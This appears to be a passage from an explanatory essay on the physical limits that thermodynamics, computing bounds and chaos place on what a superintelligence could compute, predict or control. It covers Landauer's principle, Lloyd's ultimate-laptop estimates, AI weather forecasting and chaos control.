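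When the computer acted within 1.1 milliseconds, the beads climbed the staircase. They were in the chosen region at 5.9 per cent of the checks, so each check supplied 0.22 natural units of information on average, or about a third of a bit. Per cycle, the beads gained 0.062 kT more free energy than the work the field did on them. Dividing 0.062 by 0.22 gives an efficiency of 28 per cent. Fast computation was useful because the beads kept moving after each measurement. With long delays, they had moved before the computer acted, and the same measurements and rule left them sliding down the staircase.

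None of this supports the direct claim, because the beads and the computer affected each other only through light, a camera and electrodes. The apparatus also used far more energy than it harvested. If it drew 100 watts, it would have consumed 4.4 joules per cycle, more than 10²² times what the beads gained.

### The energy of the action itself

For most purposes, the work of rearranging matter dwarfs anything that measurement could contribute. Breaking a chemical bond typically takes a few electronvolts. Pulling a carbon atom out of graphite and away from all its neighbours takes about 7.4, some 400 times the most that one bit can yield at room temperature. A kilogram of carbon contains about 5 × 10²⁵ atoms, so the energy needed to take it apart atom by atom is:

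5 × 10²⁵ atoms × 7.4 eV × 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁹ J/eV ≈ 6 × 10⁷ J

That is 60 megajoules, about the energy released by burning two litres of petrol. One bit of information about every atom, used perfectly, would offset only 0.14 megajoules of this. Storing that information would take about six trillion one-terabyte drives.

A good plan might need only a small part of the 60 megajoules, because atoms release energy when they form new bonds. Graphite and diamond are both pure carbon, and under ordinary conditions their free energies differ by only about 0.03 electronvolts per atom. A machine that recovered nearly all the energy from the new bonds could in principle turn a kilogram of graphite into diamond using about a quarter of a megajoule. A superintelligence might be very good at finding such routes, but by Sagawa and Ueda's formula, every route requires at least the difference in free energy minus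 kT ln 2 for each bit of measurement.

Learning and acting are also separate abilities. *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (Takahashi and Hayashi, 2026) proposes two scores for AI systems, both in bits per joule. One measures how much a system learns about its environment, and the other measures its capacity to influence what it later senses. Landauer's limit sets a benchmark for learning of about 3.5 × 10²⁰ bits per joule at 300 kelvin, far beyond existing hardware, but a machine that approached it could still have almost no control over its environment.

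Takahashi and Hayashi also warn against leaving out some of the resources a process uses. A machine supplied with blank memory can record a great deal while giving off almost no heat, but only because the work of blanking the memory was done outside the machine. When all the resources are counted, reasoning can reduce waste and get more out of each measurement, but it cannot replace the measurements or the work.

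### Systems that settle into the wanted state unaided

Defenders of the guided claim can reasonably reply that choosing the right plan may take very few bits. You can predict that a marble in a bowl will end up at the bottom without knowing where it starts. Principia Cybernetica Web's *The Law of Requisite Variety* gives the example of a bacterium that can only increase or decrease the rate of its random movements, yet usually manages to find food and avoid poisons in a complicated environment.

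Ashby allowed for defenses that work without identifying the threat, such as a tortoise's shell, which blocks all sorts of blows and bites. His table represents this by allowing the same outcome to appear several times in one column. If each outcome can appear up to k times, the minimum variety of outcomes falls by log k. Touchette and Lloyd's theorem covers the same cases through ΔH(blind). If the controller of the random bit had a third action, "set to 0", it would need no measurement.

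A few bits can have an even larger effect when somebody has prepared the system in advance. For example, opening a safe with a 20-bit combination might trigger a mechanism that turns off a million switches, each of which was on or off at random. A controller that learns the combination can then remove a million bits of entropy with 20 bits of measurement. This does not violate the theorem, because a blind controller that always tries one particular combination would do just as well if that combination happened to be right, so ΔH(blind) is already a million bits. Similarly, someone with the right few hundred characters, such as a bank password or an order to a factory, can move a great deal of money or steel.

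This makes the guided claim considerably more plausible, because a superintelligence would not have to track every atom it wanted to move. But the marble comes to rest only because friction turns its energy into heat, and any process that takes many starting states to one final state must give its surroundings at least as much entropy as the system loses. The system must also tend towards the wanted state. Salt dissolved in water will form crystals if the water evaporates, but a cooked egg will not become raw again however long it is left. In the safe, somebody had to build and power the mechanism.

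The few bits must also be the right ones. Picking one plan out of a million takes only 20 bits, but a machine that picks without evidence will be right about once in a million tries. It can sometimes do better without a new measurement, because people have recorded an enormous number of observations and a superintelligence could study them more thoroughly than anyone has. Whether those records contain the 20 bits depends on the problem. The combination of a particular safe, for instance, may not be written down anywhere.

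## Physical limits on energy, speed and memory in computing

Searching old records for a useful 20 bits takes computation, which requires energy, time and memory. Physicists have derived limits on how much computing a given amount of matter could do, regardless of the computer's design. These limits matter for premise 2, which assumes a superintelligence can do every computation that physics allows.

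### Why erasing a bit releases heat

Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, proposed Landauer's limit in 1961. It explained why clearing the memory of Maxwell's demon must raise the entropy of the surroundings. The limit follows from counting the states of a memory cell, such as one containing a single particle that can sit in either of two wells, the left for 0 and the right for 1. If both positions are equally likely, the cell's entropy is k ln 2. Resetting the cell to 0 from either position turns two possible states into one, and a single state has zero entropy. Total entropy cannot fall on average, so the surroundings must gain at least k ln 2. If they gain it as heat, the amount is at least kT ln 2, or 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules at 300 kelvin.

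The laws of motion support the same conclusion, because they never take two different states of an isolated system to the same later state. Seth Lloyd's 2000 paper *Ultimate physical limits to computation* explains that the information in an erased bit therefore has to go somewhere. It may only be moved to another memory cell, or it may end up in the random motion of molecules, which increases their entropy.

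Resetting is logically irreversible, meaning that the input can't always be worked out from the output. The same is true of an AND gate, which outputs 1 only when both inputs are 1, so an output of 0 could have come from any of three pairs of inputs. A chip that discards the inputs loses information, so the limit applies to it too.

### The test with a single bead

Antoine Bérut and colleagues first tested the limit in 2012, and *Information and thermodynamics* (Bérut, Petrosyan and Ciliberto, 2015) gives a fuller account. Their memory cell was a silica bead two micrometres across, in water. A laser beam switched 10,000 times a second between two spots about a micrometre apart, creating two wells that could hold the bead. At high laser power, the barrier between the wells was more than 8 kT, and the bead would typically have stayed in one well for about 3,000 seconds.

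To erase the bit, the experimenters lowered the barrier to 2.2 kT and moved the water cell faster and faster, so that the water's drag pushed the bead toward the left well. Then they stopped the cell and raised the barrier again. They used the same procedure whether the bead started on the left or the right. A camera tracked the bead, and they calculated the heat from the force on it and the distance it moved.

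They ran the procedure a few hundred times at each setting. Slower erasures released less heat. The amount was roughly kT ln 2 plus 8 kT divided by the duration in seconds, so a ten-second erasure released about 1.5 kT. Extrapolating to infinitely slow erasure gave 0.72 kT, compared with the predicted limit of 0.69 kT. Each measured average was uncertain by about 0.15 kT. Random collisions sometimes pushed the bead in the right direction, so some runs released less heat than the limit, which applies only to the average.

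The result depends on some approximations. Bérut and colleagues averaged only the runs in which the bead ended up on the left. They did not measure the heat from raising and lowering the barrier; in simulations, that heat was about a tenth of the limit. The bead also escaped while the barrier was rising in about one run in twenty. If erasure succeeds with probability p, the limit falls to kT[ln 2 + p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p)]. At one setting, erasure succeeded only 80 per cent of the time, which lowers the limit to 0.19 kT. The average heat over all runs at that setting was 0.26 kT.

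Yonggun Jun, Momchil Gavrilov and John Bechhoefer followed with *High-precision test of Landauer's principle in a feedback trap* (2014). Their apparatus created virtual wells by tracking a particle and applying the force that real wells would have exerted. This gave them tighter control than in the 2012 test, in which erasure was only partial.

### Computing without erasing

In 1949, John von Neumann suggested that every logical operation must release about kT of heat. Landauer's argument sets no such minimum for operations that preserve information, and in 1973 Charles Bennett showed how to build any computation from such operations.

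One suitable building block is the Toffoli gate, which has three inputs and three outputs. The first two bits pass through unchanged, and the third flips only if the first two are both 1. If the third bit starts at 0, it comes out as the AND of the other two. Applying the gate a second time restores the original bits, so no information is lost.

A long calculation made of such gates fills the memory with intermediate results. Charles Bennett's remedy is to run the program forwards, copy the answer into blank memory, and then run the program backwards. The backward run returns every intermediate bit to its starting value, so only the input and the answer remain and nothing has been erased. His *Notes on Landauer's Principle, Reversible Computation, and Maxwell's Demon* (2011) adds that the heat released per step can then approach zero as the machine runs more slowly. He thinks living cells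 come close to this when they copy DNA into RNA. *Physical Foundations of Landauer's Principle* (2019) also describes an experiment that moved charge through a resistor without losing any known information and released far less heat than kT ln 2.

The energy saving lasts only while no memory needs to be erased. The input and the answer still take up memory, and erasing them to reuse it takes energy for each bit. This matters for a superintelligence that keeps observing the world, because every new measurement needs blank memory, which takes energy to prepare.

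*Physical complexity and black hole quantum computers* (Reilly and Lloyd, 2025) points out that error correction also uses up blank bits and leaves random ones, which the machine must either store or erase. If the chance of flipping a bit is one in a million per operation, each operation adds about 0.00002 bits of entropy. The unavoidable heat per operation is then about 50,000 times less than Landauer's limit, but the total grows in proportion to the length of the computation. Reilly and Lloyd therefore propose measuring a computation's "physical complexity" by the free energy it uses. Computer scientists usually count steps and memory separately, and a long calculation can reuse a small memory many times. When errors occur, however, the supply of blank bits has to grow with the number of steps.

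### Disputes over what Landauer's limit shows

John Norton, a philosopher of physics, doubts that reversible computing can work at the scale of molecules. Norton (2026), in *Too Good to Be True*, argues that a machine whose forces are almost perfectly balanced will be jostled backwards about as often as forwards. For a step to end in its finished state with probability W₂ and its starting state with probability W₁, the entropy created must be:

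ΔS = k ln(W₂/W₁)

Odds of 19 to 1 require an entropy increase of 2.9k, about four times Landauer's k ln 2. Odds of a million to one require 13.8k, about 20 times Landauer's figure. The increase is the same whether or not the step erases anything, so on this view von Neumann was roughly right.

Wayne Myrvold, also a philosopher of physics, defends the standard account. Myrvold (2020), in *Shakin' All Over*, derives Landauer's limit from statistical mechanics without ignoring fluctuations. Suppose a single procedure takes each of n distinguishable states to the same final state. Let δᵢ be the dissipation when it starts from state i, meaning the entropy cost that no return process could recover. Then:

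Σ exp(−δᵢ/k) ≤ 1

For one bit, n is 2. A designer could reduce the dissipation to 0.1k when the bit starts as 0, but it would then be at least 2.35k when the bit starts as 1. The average can never be less than k ln 2.

Myrvold concedes that this theorem would have no practical importance if every molecular process wasted as much energy as Norton thinks, but he replies that thermodynamic reversibility concerns averages. Leo Szilard compared the second law to a casino, where a gambler can win occasionally but no betting system guarantees a profit. Similarly, a process can vary widely from run to run and still waste almost no energy on average.

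Norton lists Myrvold's paper among those that still neglect fluctuations. The two seem to disagree partly about what to count. Myrvold leaves the sources of the moving walls and changing fields that drive the process out of the calculation. Norton objects that moving these things also requires steps that fluctuations can undo. The objection is fair for a machine built entirely from molecules, though if one large clock drove many molecular gates, the dissipation per gate might be small.

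The two sides disagree less about erasure itself. In *The Simply Uninformed Thermodynamics of Erasure*, Norton (2025) uses thermodynamics alone to show that erasing a bit always dissipates energy if it leaves the surroundings in the same state regardless of the bit's original value. The dispute is therefore mainly about whether a machine that avoids erasure can dissipate less than Landauer's limit, and engineers cannot yet assume that it can at molecular scale.

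There is a separate dispute over whether the limit adds anything new to our understanding of the world. Norton and John Earman argued in the 1990s that the limit either follows from the second law, and so adds nothing fundamental, or needs a new principle that nobody has justified. Charles Bennett largely accepts the first option. He calls the limit in a sense a restatement of the second law, but thinks it is useful because it corrects the belief that measuring and copying must always use energy.

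Landauer went further and concluded that "information is physical", a slogan people sometimes quote in support of premise 1. In *Information Is Not Physical*, Mishra (2026) accepts the limit and the experiments but rejects this inference, because erasing a bit requires energy but keeping it in an ideal memory does not. The same bit can also be stored as a voltage, the polarization of a photon or a mark carved in stone, which would be odd if information were a physical substance. Mishra proposes that information is the structure of the alternatives open to a physical system. On this view, erasure requires energy because it reduces two alternatives to one.

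Bennett notes that most bits in a computer are not random, because the program and its input determine their values. An ordinary reset of such a bit still releases kT ln 2 of heat, because the procedure has to work for either value and lowers the barrier between them. The heat therefore depends on the physical procedure as well as on which values the bit could have had. But Mishra's main point still holds. The existence of a minimum heat for erasing memory is not evidence that matter is made of information, let alone that changing a computer's memory changes matter elsewhere.

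### How energy limits speed

A different limit connects speed with energy. In quantum mechanics, a system with average energy E above its lowest possible energy needs a time of at least πħ/2E to reach a state that a measurement could tell apart from the first with certainty. Here ħ is the reduced Planck constant, 1.05 × 10⁻³⁴ joule-seconds. Flipping a bit is a change of this kind, which gives the Margolus–Levitin bound:

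operations per second ≤ 2E/πħ

For example, a magnetic field can flip a bit stored in the spin of an atomic nucleus, and a stronger field means more energy and a faster flip. The machine must have this energy available but does not have to use it up. Dividing the work among many processors does not raise the limit, because they must share the energy. With a thousand processors, each runs a thousand times more slowly, and the total number of operations per second stays the same.

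Lloyd applied the bound to an imaginary "ultimate laptop" with a mass of one kilogram and a volume of one litre. If all its mass were available as energy, E = mc² would give 9.0 × 10¹⁶ joules, and the maximum speed would be:

2 × 9.0 × 10¹⁶ J ÷ (3.14 × 1.05 × 10⁻³⁴ J s) ≈ 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations per second

An ordinary laptop is far slower than physical limits allow because almost all its energy is locked up in the mass of its particles and it uses billions of electrons to store one bit. Simple quantum computers already flip single bits as fast as the energy of the interaction allows.

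Entropy limits memory. A system with N possible states can store log₂ N bits, which is its maximum entropy divided by k ln 2. Lloyd estimated this maximum by treating the laptop's energy as radiation filling the litre. The laptop would then store about 2.1 × 10³¹ bits at a temperature of about 590 million kelvin. He compared the laptop's contents to a thermonuclear explosion and wrote that "packaging issues alone" make the limit unlikely to be reached.

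The laptop would also overheat unless it made fewer than one error in ten billion operations. Even then, it would take in and give off 4 × 10²⁶ watts, slightly more than the Sun's output. If it ran in the sealed vault described in the first section, the heat would vaporize the vault and affect the world outside, regardless of whether the program was modelling an electron or playing chess.

Lloyd also considers a less violent machine made of ordinary matter. A kilogram contains about 10²⁵ atomic nuclei. If each stored one bit and flipped it 10¹⁵ times a second, the machine would perform 10⁴⁰ operations per second.

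### Size, light and black holes

Size also limits memory. The Bekenstein bound gives the most information that a region of radius R containing energy E can hold:

bits ≤ 2πRE/(ħc ln 2)

For one kilogram in a one-litre sphere, the bound is 1.6 × 10⁴² bits, far more than the ultimate laptop's 2.1 × 10³¹. Black holes reach the bound exactly, but ordinary matter and radiation fall far short of it.

Nothing travels faster than light, which limits how quickly the parts of a computer can communicate. Light takes a third of a nanosecond to cross the ultimate laptop, and in that time each bit could flip about ten billion times. Distant parts of the machine would therefore have to work almost independently, which suits problems that divide into separate pieces but not those in which each step depends on the last. The delay grows with size. A signal would take at least 43 milliseconds to cross a computer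 as large as the Earth, so a planet-sized mind could not react as a whole any faster than that.

Squeezing a computer lets signals cross it sooner but reduces its memory. At the extreme, a one-kilogram computer would become a black hole with a radius of 1.5 × 10⁻²⁷ metres, about a trillionth of a proton's. It could store 3.8 × 10¹⁶ bits, or about five million gigabytes. Lloyd calculated that a signal could travel around the hole in about the time a bit takes to flip, so every bit could influence every other at each step.

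| One-kilogram computer | Operations per second | Memory in bits |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary matter, one bit per nucleus | 10⁴⁰ | 10²⁵ |
| Radiation filling one litre | 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ | 2.1 × 10³¹ |
| Black hole | 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ | 3.8 × 10¹⁶ |

A programmer would have to encode the input in the matter that forms the black hole and read the answer from Hawking radiation, the faint glow through which black holes are thought to evaporate. This would work only if the radiation preserves the information, as many physicists now believe. The one-kilogram hole would last about 10⁻¹⁹ seconds, long enough for about 10³² operations. A larger hole would perform more operations but take far longer to evaporate. One with the mass of the Sun would take about 2 × 10⁶⁷ years, and the answer could not start to emerge until halfway through that time.

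Reilly and Lloyd doubt that anyone could program a black-hole computer. The number of operations over its lifetime grows as the fourth power of its mass, but its memory grows only as the square, so it would soon run out of memory to store its errors. For a one-kilogram hole, the error rate would have to be below roughly one in 10¹⁵ operations, and lower still for heavier holes. Black holes also scramble information so thoroughly that decoding the radiation might take an impossibly long computation. It therefore seems best to treat the black-hole figures as limits rather than as the specification of a machine that a superintelligence might build.

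### How far present machines are from the limits

Existing hardware is nowhere near any of these limits. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025), a rough estimate by a group that studies the transition to advanced AI, gives about 10¹³ floating-point operations (steps of arithmetic, such as multiplications) per joule for current chips. An operation that combines two 8-bit numbers into one erases 8 bits, plus a few more in the intermediate steps. At ten erasures per operation, Landauer's limit would allow about 3 × 10¹⁹ operations per joule, or three million times as many. Forethought expects the present kind of chip to improve by a factor of only about 200, so most of the remaining gain would require a new technology.

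Other estimates of the gap differ because they measure different things. Reilly and Lloyd put the energy used by one operation in a modern transistor at about 10⁻¹⁶ joules, some 35,000 times Landauer's limit. Chattopadhyay and colleagues write that today's computers use a billion times the limit. That would be about 3 × 10⁻¹² joules per bit, which is closer to the energy needed to fetch a bit from a separate memory chip than to the energy needed to switch a transistor.

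The gap in speed is much larger. According to Reilly and Lloyd, all the world's electronic computers perform about 10²¹ operations a second. Lloyd's kilogram of ordinary matter would perform 10¹⁹ times as many, without converting mass into energy. Reilly and Lloyd also point out that a human brain runs on about 20 watts while training a large language model takes megawatts, and they infer that general AI will need designs closer to biology. The comparison is a bit unfair because it sets the power used to train a model against the power used to run a brain. It also doesn't rule out an inefficient but highly capable machine, if its owner can pay for the electricity.

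Building more computers could add to the gains from improving them. Forethought estimates that solar power collected on Earth could support about 100,000 times as much AI hardware as in 2025, and that capturing the Sun's whole output would multiply that by another billion. These limits therefore give little reason to expect physics to stop AI from improving soon. They do rule out infinite computing, so premise 2 fails if it assumes a superintelligence could complete every computation a mathematician could define.

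These limits don't measure what a computer can do to the rest of the world, which still depends on its actuators and their energy supply. Even getting information in and out could take a long time. Lloyd considers a memory of 10²³ bits. Reading all of it through a single channel at a trillion bits a second would take thousands of years.

### Why exhaustive search stays impossible

Lloyd's *Computational capacity of the universe* (2002) applied the same bounds to the observable universe. Its matter could have performed at most about 10¹²⁰ operations since the Big Bang, on about 10⁹⁰ bits, or up to about 10¹²⁰ bits if gravity can store information too. The estimate for operations is the square of the ratio of the universe's age to the Planck time (5.4 × 10⁻⁴⁴ seconds), the timescale at which quantum theory and gravity become equally important. This estimate is an upper limit on what any computer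 could have done by now, whether or not one regards the universe itself as a computer.

Lloyd's figure of 10¹²⁰ operations is about 2³⁹⁹. A problem with 400 independent yes-or-no choices has 2⁴⁰⁰ possible answers, so all the matter in the observable universe could not have checked them one by one, even at a single operation per answer. The figure is approximate, but each extra choice doubles the number of answers, so an error of a factor of 1,000 would change the threshold by only about ten choices. A quantum computer can search an unstructured list of N answers in roughly √N steps, which would raise the threshold to about 800 choices.

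Many practical problems are larger than this. Thompson's chip took 1,800 bits to configure, which allows about 10⁵⁴² settings. Yet his genetic algorithm found one that worked after about a quarter of a million trials, because small changes to a fairly good circuit sometimes produced a better one. A superintelligence could exploit such patterns much more skilfully. But a wrong guess at a random 400-bit password may give no clue that it was close, even if only one bit is wrong. If so, and if the password's owner has left no other weakness to exploit, even a computer made from all the matter in the observable universe would almost certainly fail to guess it.

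## Limits on predicting what will happen

Some forecasts would be impossible even with unlimited computing power, because a forecast also depends on how accurately the forecaster knows the present. In many systems, a small error stays small. An astronomer who misjudges the size of a planet's orbit by a kilometre will be only about ten kilometres wrong about its position one orbit later. In a chaotic system, a small error in the starting state grows exponentially and soon ruins the forecast.

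### Chaos and the Lyapunov exponent

Imagine two copies of a chaotic system that start a tiny distance δ₀ apart. After a time t, the distance between them is roughly:

δ(t) ≈ δ₀ e^(λt)

The number λ is the Lyapunov exponent, the average exponential rate at which the gap grows. More exactly, it is the value that (1/t) ln(δ(t)/δ₀) approaches when the initial gap δ₀ is extremely small and the time t is long. A positive exponent is the usual sign of chaos.

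A forecast remains useful until its error reaches some tolerable size, Δ. Setting δ(T) equal to Δ and solving for T gives the length of the useful forecast:

T ≈ (1/λ) ln(Δ/δ₀)

The measurement error appears only inside the logarithm, so each tenfold improvement in precision extends the forecast by the same amount of time, 2.3/λ. Suppose a forecaster who measures to one part in a thousand can predict 10 days ahead. Predicting 20 days ahead then requires a precision of one part in a million, and 30 days requires one part in a billion.

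### Twelve bounces of a pinball

Jeffrey Heninger of AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI, works out the limits on prediction for a simplified game of pinball. Three round disks of radius R = 2 cm stand in a triangle, at least L = 5 cm apart. The ball bounces between them without friction or loss of speed, and the player wants to keep it there as long as possible.

Suppose the ball approaches a disk along a line that passes a distance b from the disk's centre. It strikes the surface at an angle θ, where b = R sin θ, and the bounce turns its path by 2θ. A second ball travels parallel to the first, a tiny distance db to one side. It strikes at an angle that differs by dθ = db/(R cos θ), so the two balls leave with an angle of 2dθ between their paths. By the time they have crossed the gap to the next disk, the distance between them is at least:

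2L dθ = (2L/R)(db/cos θ) ≥ (2L/R) db = 5 db

Each bounce therefore multiplies the error by at least five, which makes the Lyapunov exponent at least ln 5, or 1.6 per bounce. An initial error of 10⁻¹⁰ metres, about the width of an atom, grows to at least 5¹² × 10⁻¹⁰ metres, or 2.4 cm, after 12 bounces. That is more than the radius of a disk, so one ball could hit the next disk squarely while the other missed it. Heninger concludes that no intelligence, however great, could predict the game more than 12 bounces ahead. Better equipment that improved the aim from a micrometre to the width of an atom, a factor of 10,000, would extend the prediction by fewer than six bounces.

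### The quantum floor under precision

Heninger attributes the atomic limit to Heisenberg's uncertainty principle, under which the product of the uncertainties in an object's position and momentum is at least ħ/2. Measuring the ball's position more precisely makes its velocity less certain, and that uncertainty then makes the forecast unreliable.

The uncertainty principle does set a minimum error, but for something as heavy as a pinball that minimum is far smaller than an atom. If the position of an 80-gram ball is known to within 10⁻¹⁰ metres, its velocity must be uncertain by at least about 7 × 10⁻²⁴ metres per second. For a ball moving at one metre per second, the best trade-off between the two uncertainties leaves an error of about 10⁻¹⁷ metres at the next disk. That is ten million times smaller than an atom, but it adds only ten predictable bounces to Heninger's 12, for a total of 22.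 The thermal motion of atoms in the ball and disks would probably make the path unpredictable sooner. Heninger's figure is therefore too low for a strictly quantum limit, but the true limit is close to it because the number of predictable bounces grows only logarithmically with precision.

A fully quantum calculation does not solve the problem. It represents the ball as a wave packet, a localized wave whose strength gives the probability of finding the ball at each place. The centre of the packet follows the ordinary path, while its width grows at the rate set by the Lyapunov exponent. Once the packet is as wide as a disk, another bounce or two spreads it across the whole machine. The equations predict this spreading exactly, but a player sees the ball in one place, and the equations give only the probability of each place.

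Interpretations of quantum mechanics differ on what happens at that point. In collapse interpretations, the ball turns up in one place by chance, and nothing beforehand determined which. In Hugh Everett's many-worlds interpretation, the ball turns up at each possible place in at least one branch of reality, and observers cannot tell in advance which place they will see. In the pilot-wave theory of Louis de Broglie and David Bohm, the ball always had an exact position that determined its path, but nobody can measure that position more precisely than the uncertainty principle allows. The interpretations differ on whether the future is already settled, but the same limit on prediction applies in all three.

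### AI weather forecasts and the two-week limit

Weather may be even harder to predict than the formula for T suggests. In pinball, small and large errors grow at the same rate until they are as big as the disks. In the atmosphere, errors in small, fast motions such as the gusts inside a thunderstorm grow much faster than errors in the position of a large storm. The meteorologist Edward Lorenz argued in 1969 that this could limit how far ahead weather can be predicted, however precise the measurements.

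In a standard model of turbulence, an eddy of half the size turns over in about 63 per cent of the time. Suppose an error takes a time τ to spread from eddies of half the largest size to the largest ones. An error that starts in ever smaller eddies must climb more steps, but each extra step is quicker, and the total time is:

τ(1 + 0.63 + 0.63² + …) ≈ 2.7τ

In this model, the forecast fails by then however small the initial error. Meteorologists call this the real butterfly effect to distinguish it from ordinary chaos.

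The familiar two-week limit on weather forecasts comes from a 1966 report by Jule Charney and colleagues, who extrapolated from a computer model in which errors doubled every five days. Vonich and Hakim (2025), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, cite a later estimate of about 15 days for the middle latitudes if forecasters could cut today's initial errors tenfold. Simulations that include convection put the limit at 17 days in the middle latitudes and more than 20 in the tropics.

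AI has improved weather forecasts without reaching these limits. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) began issuing operational AI forecasts in 2025. According to ECMWF's *2025 forecast evaluation met with positive feedback*, these forecasts had errors 5 to 15 per cent lower than those of its physics-based model for most variables, up to 15 days ahead. For rain, they gave up to a day of extra warning. Google DeepMind's *AI model achieves breakthrough in forecasting cyclones* (2026) also reports up to an extra day of warning for cyclones.

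Forecasters often call a forecast skilful as long as the correlation between its predicted departures from normal weather and the actual ones is above 0.6. Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* that, by this standard, their AI model stayed skilful for 9.1 days and a version of Huawei's AI model Pangu-Weather for 9.3 days.

Beyond two weeks, useful weather forecasts predict averages and probabilities. ECMWF's *AIFS-SUBS* (2026) describes an experimental AI model that matches the skill of ECMWF's physics-based system from the second week to the sixth. At the end of November 2026, the AI model forecast that Christmas week would be about 1 °C warmer than normal in most of Europe. ECMWF presents this as a shift in likelihood, because most of the information in the starting state is lost after about two weeks.

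Vonich and Hakim obtained a much longer match with past weather. For each of 732 starting times in 2020, they compared a forecast from GraphCast, an AI model from Google DeepMind, with the weather that followed. They then traced the error back through the neural network to find which changes to the starting conditions would reduce it. After many rounds of adjusting those conditions, the error at ten days was 86 per cent lower on average. For 61 of the cases, they used higher numerical precision, and forecasts of the pressure pattern stayed skilful for 27.5 days.

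This method works only when the later weather is already known, so it can't produce forecasts. It shows that some starting conditions keep GraphCast close to the real weather for nearly a month. But when Vonich and Hakim gave the same starting conditions to Pangu-Weather, the reduction in error peaked at 21 per cent on the fourth day. The adjustments had evidently compensated for many of GraphCast's flaws. In *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models*, Vonich and Hakim (2026) then left the starting conditions alone and adjusted GraphCast's internal weights, with similar improvements. So a good match does not show whether the original error came from the starting conditions or the model.

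Work by Hassanzadeh and colleagues gives another reason to doubt that the atmosphere itself is predictable for a month. They found that AI weather models lack the butterfly effect, the rapid growth of small errors, and a model without that growth can't be used to measure how long the real atmosphere stays predictable. They traced the problem to training data that leave out the smallest and fastest motions. The Pangu-Weather version that stayed skilful for 9.3 days advances in 24-hour steps. A version with one-hour steps did show rapid, butterfly-like error growth, but its forecasts were skilful for only 2.0 days. *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* (Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues, 2026) reports that newer AI models, which generate many possible forecasts, also struggle to reproduce the fast early growth of small errors.

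Hassanzadeh and colleagues think the omission helps explain why the models forecast so well. The models learn the average effect of small motions on large ones without simulating the small motions and their fast-growing errors. An earlier estimate held that forecasting from past data alone would require about 10³⁰ years of records, but about 40 years turned out to be enough. The estimate was wrong about how much data a learner needs, which is a good reason to be cautious about other claims that a task is hopeless. The two-week limit is a different kind of claim, and AI forecasts have not yet broken it.

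### The argument from chaos and the replies

Heninger and Johnson (2023) argue in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* that chaos limits what even a superintelligence can predict. They allow it any amount of computing power and memory and require only that it obey the laws of physics. In 1814, Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined an intellect that knew every force and every position in nature and could therefore see the future as clearly as the past. Heninger and Johnson reply that even if exact knowledge of the present would give exact knowledge of the future, approximate knowledge soon stops being enough for even approximate predictions. Because agents plan by predicting, extra intelligence becomes much less useful where chaos prevents prediction.

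Heninger and Johnson allow that a chaotic system's statistics are often predictable. For example, a region's climate can be predicted even when its weather can't. But sometimes the statistics themselves change chaotically, or the system can settle into any of several patterns depending on how it starts. They also suggest that chaos in the brain might make people harder to manipulate. Single neurons can behave chaotically, but Heninger and Johnson acknowledge that nobody knows whether the whole brain amplifies atomic-scale noise enough to change what a person does.

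Most of the replies accept the physics but dispute what follows from it. One reply comes from Heninger's own example, pinball. Expert players catch the ball on a flipper and aim for ramps that return it to them, so they spend little time in the chaotic part of the machine. In the discussion of *Superintelligence is not omniscience* on the forum LessWrong, one commenter points out that people treat the weather similarly, by preparing for whatever happens. A good roof keeps the rain out whether or not anyone predicted it. Another commenter suggests asking for plans that "do not rely on predicting unpredictable things".

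A third objection is that the essay conflates omniscience with room for improvement. An AI equivalent to ten trillion very able people, each thinking a hundred times faster than normal, still could not forecast next month's storms, but it would be vastly more capable than humanity. A commenter notes that ordinary people already manipulate one another without predicting each other's every thought.

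These replies seem right about most plans. Chaos remains a serious obstacle to a plan that depends on one detailed chain of events and allows no correction. For example, nobody could push a cloud today and count on rain over a particular field in two months. But Heninger and Johnson do not show that important goals usually require such plans. If important goals did, people would find them just as hard to achieve as a superintelligence would.

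### How to control a chaotic system

Sometimes an engineer can remove an instability. For example, rapidly vibrating a pendulum's pivot up and down can hold the pendulum upright without a sensor. In other cases, an engineer can control the system with little force, because the instability soon amplifies small pushes.

Ott, Grebogi and Yorke (1990), in *Controlling Chaos*, showed how to exploit this. Chaotic systems typically contain an infinite number of periodic motions, which would repeat forever if nothing disturbed them. All of them are unstable, so the system passes close to one, follows it briefly and wanders off. The method uses small nudges to keep the system on a periodic motion that the experimenter has chosen:

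1. Record one changing quantity, such as the position of a vibrating ribbon. Each reading, combined with a few earlier ones, is enough to identify the system's state, so the experimenter does not need to know its equations.
2. Note the state each time the motion passes a chosen mark. A motion that repeats on every circuit returns to the same point.
3. Find such a point in the recordings, and measure how quickly nearby states approach it in some directions and move away from it in others.
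4. Change an adjustable setting slightly, such as the strength of a magnetic field, and measure how far the point moves.
5. Wait until the system comes close to the point by itself, then adjust the setting to send it back.

The size of the adjustment follows from a short calculation. Let x be the system's distance from the chosen point in the unstable direction, and suppose this distance grows by a factor μ on each pass. If the experimenter shifts the point by s, the system's next position is s + μ(x − s). Setting this equal to zero gives:

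s = μx/(μ − 1)

For instance, if distances from the point triple on each pass and the system is 2 mm to the right of the point, the experimenter shifts the point 3 mm to the right. The system is now 1 mm to the left of the shifted point, so the next pass puts it 3 mm to the left of the shifted point, which is where the point was originally. The experimenter can then return the setting to normal until the system drifts again.

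The average wait in step 5 is longer when only smaller adjustments are permitted. Noise sometimes knocks the system away, and then the wait begins again. Still, *Control Principles of Complex Networks* (2015) lists real systems on which the method has worked: a magnetic ribbon, an electronic circuit, a laser, a loop of circulating fluid and an oscillating chemical reaction. Ott (2006), in *Controlling Chaos*, adds heart tissue, and describes a related technique that steers a system towards a distant target. In 1985, NASA used chaotic motion under the gravity of the Earth and the Moon to send an old probe with little fuel left to a comet.

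Controlling a chaotic system this way requires a sensor, an actuator connected to the right setting, fresh information on each pass, and a controller that responds before the error grows too large. Sensitivity to small pushes therefore means that control takes little energy, but it doesn't make control possible at a distance. If the connection breaks, the system soon resumes its chaotic motion. A LessWrong commenter adds that even someone much less intelligent could cancel the pushes if they had a faster feedback loop.

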